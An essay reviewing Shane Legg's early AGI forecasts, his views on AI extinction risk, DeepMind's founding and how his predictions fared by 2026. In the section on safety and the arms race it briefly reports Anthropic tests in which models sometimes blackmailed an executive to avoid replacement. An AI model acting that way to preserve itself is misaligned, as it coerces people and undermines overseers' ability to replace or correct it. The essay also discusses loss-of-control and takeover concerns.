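Wood warned that somebody might take an algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop and run it on a supercomputer, and that superintelligence might suddenly appear, with unpredictable results. The supercomputer in the scenario is a thousand times faster than the desktop, so a program that could use all the extra speed would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. That would be alarming even if the program thought no better than before. But the scenario depends on the algorithm scaling this well, which nobody could know in 2009.

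Wood considered shifting research from AGI in general to Friendly AI, but thought this would be very hard because independent groups were working all over the world. He also considered looking for reasons to believe that AGI would take longer, but called relying on that reckless. A commenter, Dirk Bruere, suspected that people could create Friendly AI only once they understood AGI, by which time it might be too late.

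Legg's August proposal was another possible response, but it has a weakness in this scenario. A parent organisation can make only its own teams' designs safer. If many groups are racing towards AGI, it helps only if one of its teams gets there first or the others adopt its methods. Legg had found the same difficulty in SIAI's plan, although several teams have a better chance of winning than one. This difficulty also gives a safety-minded researcher a reason to join the race.

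### The June 2011 interview

Legg explained his views on risk most fully in June 2011, when he answered emailed questions from an interviewer surveying experts for the website LessWrong. The interviewer introduced him as a theorist and didn't mention DeepMind, which was then seven months old.

The interviewer also asked how likely it was that "badly done AI" would cause human extinction. Legg said that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

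These figures may not be the overall risk he saw from AI, because the question assumed that somebody had built the AI badly and Legg didn't make clear whether he was keeping that assumption. If he was, the overall risk also depends on how likely people are to build it badly, which he didn't estimate. The tenfold range shows how little he thought anyone knew. Still, even 5 per cent is a very high chance of extinction from a technology he thought as likely as not to arrive by 2028.

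He thought prolonged suffering was much less likely than extinction, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently", and he didn't expect anyone to design a machine to maximise suffering. One reader objected that even extinction was unlikely, because an intelligent machine would value history and keep some humans for what they could teach it. But by the reader's own account, these humans would be only a tiny remnant.

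Asked how quickly a human-level machine might improve itself, Legg described a less dramatic process than I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. He suspected that the humans who understood the system would first scale it up well beyond human level, and that the machine would then probably start improving itself. The next stage "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithm might gain little from extra computing power. If so, moving a program to an exaflop machine might achieve much less than the Halloween Scenario suggests. Having humans do the first scaling would also give them a chance to stop and work on safety, as his 2009 plan requires.

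Holden Karnofsky (2011) of the charity evaluator GiveWell had made a similar point a month earlier, in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SIAI. Karnofsky expected teams of humans and computers to surpass unaided humans, including at understanding intelligence, before computers did so alone. He thought the tools these teams developed might make SIAI's early theoretical work irrelevant before AGI arrived.

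Legg was almost as doubtful about such work. When the interviewer asked whether people should learn to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Although his own thesis had proposed a definition and a measure of intelligence, he said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work. He thought they could usefully address some theoretical questions, but that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

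A reader replied that understanding AGI doesn't require building it, and that researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that they were safe and only then explore them. That plan is reasonable for designs whose behaviour people can work out on paper. Legg had reason to doubt that AGI would be such a design, because he had already argued in his thesis that research on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

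Legg wanted far more money for reducing the risks, but warned that more money alone might not help much and could even make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that serious study of the risks would remain on the fringe until people believed that human-level AGI might arrive in their lifetimes. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about the latter.

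Legg thought awareness of AI risk was too low, but he also feared that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Public warnings could therefore backfire, because they also draw attention to how powerful the technology could be.

The last question asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. Legg chose a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from a stream of perceptual input and transfer its understanding between games. If one existed, he would think "we'll be getting close". His new company was well placed to work towards this because one of his co-founders was a games designer.

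### How DeepMind began

Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis was a former chess prodigy who had run his own games studio and then started a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2005. He and Legg met at the university, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the company.

Legg and Hassabis had similar ideas about the brain. In March 2010 Legg argued in an Oxford Martin School seminar, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, that neuroscience offered useful design insights for AGI. In August Hassabis told an audience in San Francisco that AGI researchers should borrow the brain's general methods of processing information without copying its physical wiring. He compared copying the wiring to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works.

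Hassabis was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a conference SIAI hosted. *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists talks by both Hassabis and Legg, who spoke on universal measures of intelligence. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who funded the event.

Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for a book about him, described Hassabis's approach to Thiel at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis knew that Thiel was a strong chess player, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of the company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company. According to Mallaby, Thiel put in $2 million for half of it. Hodson gives the sum as £1.4 million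 out of a total of £2 million, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, also helped Legg find an investor for DeepMind, a year after Legg had told SIAI to back several AGI teams. According to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, likewise credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind and Thiel.

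Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, an old friend of Hassabis, officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010. Hassabis later recalled, in a conversation reported by McDowell (2026), that the business plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else". The founders were familiar with the subject of safety, though the slogan doesn't mention it. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity, and that Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

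In a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel, by contrast, had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the expected leap to superhuman machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive.

### How closely DeepMind followed the 2009 plan

In "Funding safe AGI", Legg had proposed a parent organisation that would fund competing teams. DeepMind was more like one of those teams, a single company building its own systems, and its main early investor was not choosing projects for their safety. A later reader was therefore too generous in crediting Legg with achieving many of the proposal's ambitious goals.

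The other part of the plan, developing safety ideas in the background, started slowly. In October 2023 Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group", but also that its first safety hire came in "2013 or so". This researcher had already published on AGI safety but agreed to work on it only part-time, because he feared that giving up other AI research would damage his career. So for DeepMind's first two or three years, any safety group must have consisted of people who had joined to do other work.

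DeepMind came closest to the plan when it sold itself to Google in January 2014. An anonymous source quoted by Hodson said the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. The agreement resembles Legg's idea of tightening safety as a project advances, although an oversight board decides who controls a system and doesn't make its design safer. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

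None of these accounts traces the company's structure or the agreement to Legg's post. The evidence for SIAI's influence is better. Yudkowsky helped with the introduction to Thiel, and Hagey describes him as an inspiration to one of DeepMind's co-founders, presumably Legg. Tallinn became involved later and had a smaller role. Replying to a claim in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that his fund had missed the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent.

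### Building what one fears

Legg was helping to build the technology he considered the century's greatest risk. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's reprint of a New York Times history of the AI race, criticizes a whole group of founders for doing this. According to the article, the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it", and distrust then drove them to compete.

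The charge is especially awkward for Legg because of the Halloween Scenario. If AGI is likely to arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe, building it sooner leaves even less time to learn how.

When Patel put the objection to him in 2023, Legg conceded part of it, saying "I think we have accelerated capabilities". But he found it hard to judge what would have happened without DeepMind. The company had not created ImageNet, the image collection that drew much investment into the field, but it had built AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaGo had changed some minds. Other well-funded groups were working on similar ideas, and he thought much of the progress would have come "before too long anyway". He also hoped that DeepMind's open discussion of safety and its published research had given the subject credibility.

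OpenAI's founding weakens the claim that others would have done it anyway. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations about a conversation in which Elon Musk argued that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind and failed, and in 2015 he and Sam Altman set up OpenAI as a rival. Musk might have entered the field without that conversation, but in Mallaby's account, DeepMind's example and a warning about AI both helped create a competitor.

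Legg also argued that safety and capability can't be fully separated. He told Patel that trying to contain a very powerful system probably wouldn't work, so people would have to make the system itself ethical. To act ethically, a machine must foresee the results of its actions, understand human ethics and reason reliably about both. These abilities also make it more capable. Patel objected that a machine could understand ethics and still care about something else. Legg answered that people would have to specify the principles it should follow, then keep checking its reasoning and decisions.

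That answer explains why some safety research needs capable systems, but not why the same people should hurry to build them. The better defence of Legg's choice is his 2011 claim that safety work would remain shaky until researchers understood what they were trying to make safe. If that is true, an early start is useful only to the extent that somebody uses it to work on safety, but DeepMind's first safety specialist worked part-time and joined about three years after the company was founded.

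## How the predictions had held up by December 2026

Most of the deadlines Legg set between 2009 and 2011 had passed by December 2026, but the main one, for human-level AGI, had not, because his 90 per cent range runs to 2036. In *The Teenies* he hoped his predictions were specific enough for "a decent analysis come 2020", and most of them were.

| Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
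|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer reaches about 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 2020 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in November 2020; 10¹⁸ in May 2022 | Narrow miss |
| Supercomputers head for 10²⁰ FLOPS | Before 2030 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ in November 2026 | Very likely a miss on his measure; AI clusters got there at low precision |
| Desktops with 10¹⁵ FLOPS are widely available | Early 2020s | Expensive machines only, at 8-bit precision | Partly right |
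| Graphics card market collapses (softened two weeks later) | 2020 | Demand boomed | Wrong |
| Face recognition and machine translation stay limited to uses where errors matter little | 2020 | Phones used faces to approve payments from 2017 | Wrong for faces |
| Deep belief networks and similar methods yield a substitute for the cortex | End of 2019 | Deep learning won, with other methods and mostly on text | Partly right |
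| Scientists understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well | 2020 | The main idea survived; the details stayed in dispute | Partly right |
| More and better-funded AGI groups, none near human level | 2020 | OpenAI and others started; none came near | Right |
| Concern about AI becomes less fringe but not mainstream | 2020 | It did | Right |
| Impressive proto-AGI | End of 2019 | Separate skills only; Gato came close in 2022 | Miss |
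| Broad game-playing with transfer means AGI is within five years | None | Arguably met in 2024 or 2025 | Open |
| No practical theory of Friendly AI | Early 2020s | None existed | Right |
| Companies or governments may panic and start an arms race | None | A race began, mostly in public | Largely right |
| Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, average 2028 | Not yet, according to Legg in September 2026 | Open |

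### Computing power

Legg's supercomputer forecast used LINPACK scores, which measure arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. In November 2020, the twice-yearly supercomputer ranking TOP500 (2020) put Japan's Fugaku first with 442 petaflops, a little under half of what he had predicted. The American machine Frontier passed the predicted speed with 1.102 exaflops, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). That was 17 months after the end of 2020, a small error for a forecast made a decade ahead.

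Fugaku had already passed 10¹⁸ operations per second at lower precision. TOP500's *June 2020* (2020) gave its peak speed as over an exaflop at the lower precision common in machine learning, and insideHPC's *At SC20* (2020) reported 2 exaflops on a benchmark designed for AI. Legg's prediction still missed, because he had plotted LINPACK scores.

He will miss 10²⁰ by far more. The fastest machine in November 2026 was China's LineShine at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The record had taken four and a half years to double. It would have to rise 45-fold in three years to reach 10²⁰ (100 exaflops) before 2030, and at the recent pace that would take until about 2051. 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that all 500 machines on the list together reached 19.57 exaflops, a fifth of the target.

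Computing still kept growing. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the November list had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history, because AI data centres were absorbing the new hardware. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach 10²⁰ in theory. Elon Musk's company xAI switched on a cluster of that size in 2024. Reaching 10²⁰ in 64-bit arithmetic would take about 1.5 million H100s.

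Legg's forecast, as he wrote it, should be judged at 64-bit precision. But he was interested in supercomputers because he wanted to know when AGI would have enough computing power, and neural networks work well at lower precision, so on that question he was, if anything, too cautious.

The same problem affects his assumption about desktops. The 10¹³ FLOPS he cited in 2009 for a PC with two good graphics cards was a single-precision (32-bit) figure. Two of Nvidia's best consumer cards of late 2022 reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ at that precision, or about a sixth of a petaflop. They exceeded a petaflop with 8-bit numbers, but few people owned such a machine.

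Desktops mattered less than in the Halloween Scenario, where researchers moved a nearly human-level program from a desktop to a supercomputer. The companies that built the leading models used large clusters from early on and scaled up in stages, testing each generation before training the next. No superintelligence appeared suddenly in the early 2020s.

Legg's worst prediction was about the graphics card market. A reader, Roko, offered to bet that high-end gaming PCs would still have dedicated graphics chips in 2020. Legg declined because such cards could still exist after the market had collapsed. He was considering how much realism gamers would pay for, and compared them with listeners who don't mind the sound quality of an MP3. Yet a few days earlier he had written that these cards sped up the training of neural networks a hundredfold. He left this use out of his market forecast, though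 it later made Nvidia one of the world's most valuable companies.

### The algorithms

Legg's guess about a substitute cortex was right about the broad field but wrong about the methods. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* listed deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models and slow feature analysis, none of which became the basis of the leading systems. After 2012 researchers found they could train deep networks directly on large data sets, and they mostly dropped the layer-by-layer training that deep belief networks used. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

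A generous reader could still judge Legg entirely right. His phrase "hierarchical temporal generative models" fits GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from February 2019, which has many layers, processes sequences and generates new ones. Legg had also proposed combining such models with reinforcement learning, which developers later did, first to make models behave as people wanted and then to improve their reasoning.

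But his phrase is broad enough to fit many systems that nobody had thought of in 2009. He also expected the model to build up abstract ideas from a stream of sights and sounds, as the cortex does. Language models got most of their abilities from text, in which people had already done much of that abstraction. Nothing in his posts suggests he expected predicting text to take a system so far. His 2011 definition of proto-AGI lists language as just one item alongside vision, hearing and movement.

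Legg was closer to right about machine translation. He told a reader that near-perfect translation would require a computer to understand the world, so it might have to wait for something "quite close to AGI". Translation programs improved a great deal before anything like that existed, but the best translators now are general-purpose language models, as his argument would suggest.

In 2009 Legg thought the question of which version of temporal difference learning the brain uses "should clear up in the next year or so", but neuroscientists were still publishing alternatives to the whole theory in 2022. AI developers didn't have to wait for an answer, because they already had their own reinforcement learning methods.

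### Proto-AGI and the games milestone

By the end of 2019, separate programs had most of the skills Legg wanted in a proto-AGI. GPT-2 wrote passable text, other networks recognised speech and images, and OpenAI had taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. DeepMind's MuZero learned chess, Go and dozens of Atari games without being given the rules, but it had to be trained from scratch on each one. Nobody had combined these skills in a single system that could also solve new problems.

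DeepMind came close to proto-AGI in May 2022 with Gato, a single neural network with 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It played Atari games, described images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. But Gato could not process sound, and it learned mainly by copying recordings of more specialised programs. It usually needed extra training to handle a new task, so it was weakest at the part of Legg's definition that distinguished proto-AGI from a collection of separate skills.

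Legg's prediction was more than two years too early, even if somebody could have built Gato in 2019. GPT-2 was slightly larger, so size was no obstacle. But Legg predicted that he would see such a system, which depended on what people would choose to build as well as what they could build.

The games milestone is harder to date because Legg asked for a "really wide range of games", learned from raw perception, with understanding carried over from one game to another. In 2015 DeepMind reported a program that learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels, but it had to learn each game separately. If Legg had not included transfer, his milestone would have failed, because there was still no human-level AI five years later.

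DeepMind's SIMA, announced in March 2024, more plausibly met it. SIMA followed instructions in everyday language in several commercial 3D games, using only the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. Versions trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the remaining game as versions trained on that game alone. But SIMA carried out short tasks such as "climb the ladder" and didn't master whole games. In November 2025, its successor, SIMA 2, pursued longer goals in unfamiliar games. Legg's five years end in 2029 if the 2024 system counts, or in 2030 if only SIMA 2 does.

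### Safety and the arms race

Legg was right that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s, and there was still none in 2026. The theory's supporters wanted a method that would keep an AI safe "no matter how super-intelligent" it became, as Wood put it. Developers instead have training methods that make bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, placed in a fictional firm, sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika now direct the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Their launch essay in September 2026 named "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a concern, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

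This was an easy prediction, because a tiny field was unlikely to solve a very hard problem. Legg's arms-race warning was more impressive. He had feared that by the time mainstream researchers worried about AI, companies or governments might already be starting to panic. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red". The following May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Legg, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

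Governments also joined the rivalry. LineShine is a product of it, since US export controls forced the Shenzhen centre to build the system without American graphics chips. 翁 also describes the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to speed up AI and science with supercomputers from national laboratories and private companies.

Legg was wrong about the secrecy, and Google's managers feared a competitor's product more than AI itself. By September 2026, some competitors wanted to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower releases of the most advanced models, and Legg told the Financial Times that the idea was "worth considering".

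### Has human-level AGI arrived?

Legg had considered 2025 the most likely year for AGI, but by his own account the year passed without it. *Shane Legg’s Vision* (Losey, 2023) and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* both reported that he told Patel in October 2023 that he still saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI". In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

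Legg's date stayed the same, but what he was predicting may have changed. Losey took him to mean a machine equal to humans "in every respect". Minimal AGI is much less than that, since it only has to do the cognitive tasks most people can do. In the December 2025 interview, Legg reserved exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, for "full AGI", which The Decoder reports he expected three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

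In 2009 Legg wrote "roughly human level AGI" without defining it. It is fair to read this as minimal AGI, because the typical human can't write a symphony and "roughly" suggests a low bar. But the test he now proposes is strict. A system must pass every typical human task, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. A machine could be roughly as capable as a person long before it passed that test.

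His recent publications don't settle the matter. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to full AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report Legg co-wrote with Hutter and others, starts from "human-level" AGI and examines what comes after it. It describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. That is a higher bar than in Legg's early work, where superintelligence only had to far exceed an individual.

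By a looser definition, AGI was very close by the end of 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) defined AGI as a machine that matches most human experts at most mental work done on computers, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. He judged that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" there. Given a single request, the model worked out how to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it. Asked to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it did work that Mollick thought would have taken people months. But its first version was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't identify this problem until he complained.

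Epoch AI found larger gaps when it tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October the best two models averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work.

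These results count against full AGI more than against minimal AGI, because most people couldn't do an Epoch researcher's job either. Current systems still fail at some basic tasks, as the launch essay acknowledges, and this is better evidence that minimal AGI hasn't arrived. In Legg's two stages, machines master ordinary tasks before exceptional ones, but current models do expert work and still fail at things most people find easy. Legg foresaw this unevenness in June 2011, when he called "human level" a vague term and expected machines to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

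Recent progress makes 2028 look more plausible than it did a few years ago. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that AI researchers had expected too little progress and that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had done worse. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Hassabis, one of those optimists, said in August 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

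Legg also predicted in 2009 that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. Some people, including Legg himself, currently say that AGI has not arrived, but the prediction is nearly impossible to grade because people would also say this if AGI had not arrived.

### How much one forecast can show

Legg's 2009 curve has its median near the end of 2026, which means it gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by then, so AGI's absence in December 2026 hardly counts against him. Even an arrival in 2035 would fall inside his 90 per cent range. The wide range conveys his uncertainty honestly, but it also means the forecast will take a long time to refute.

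A correct prediction would also be some evidence, but far from proof, that Legg knew something other forecasters didn't. If AGI arrived in 2028, it would do so in a year to which Legg's curve gave a probability of about 6 per cent. Attendees of the AGI-09 conference gave a 40 per cent probability to the period from 2020 to 2040, or about 2 per cent a year if spread evenly. The comparison is rough because they were forecasting a machine that passes the Turing test. On these figures, the arrival would favour Legg's forecast over theirs by three to one, so someone who had trusted both equally would now give his a 75 per cent chance of being the better one.

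That calculation also assumes that people would have paid attention to Legg's forecast whatever happened. The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected are spread over many decades, so some of them will look prescient whenever AGI arrives. People would have quoted somebody else if it had come in 2015, and they will if it comes in 2070. This objection is weaker in Legg's case because he published his forecast repeatedly and kept to it for years when few people cared. But many people read his old posts today because he co-founded DeepMind, and he might not have become famous if AI had made little progress.

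Legg's work at DeepMind also complicates the test, because he spent the years after 2010 trying to make his forecast come true. But he had settled on 2025 eleven years before the company existed, and the large text models that brought AGI close came mainly from OpenAI, building on Google's transformer, so his own work can explain only part of any success the forecast had.

Legg helps write the definitions that people will use to judge his forecasts. With an easy definition, he could have claimed in 2026 that his 1999 forecast had come true almost on time, but he said it was too early.
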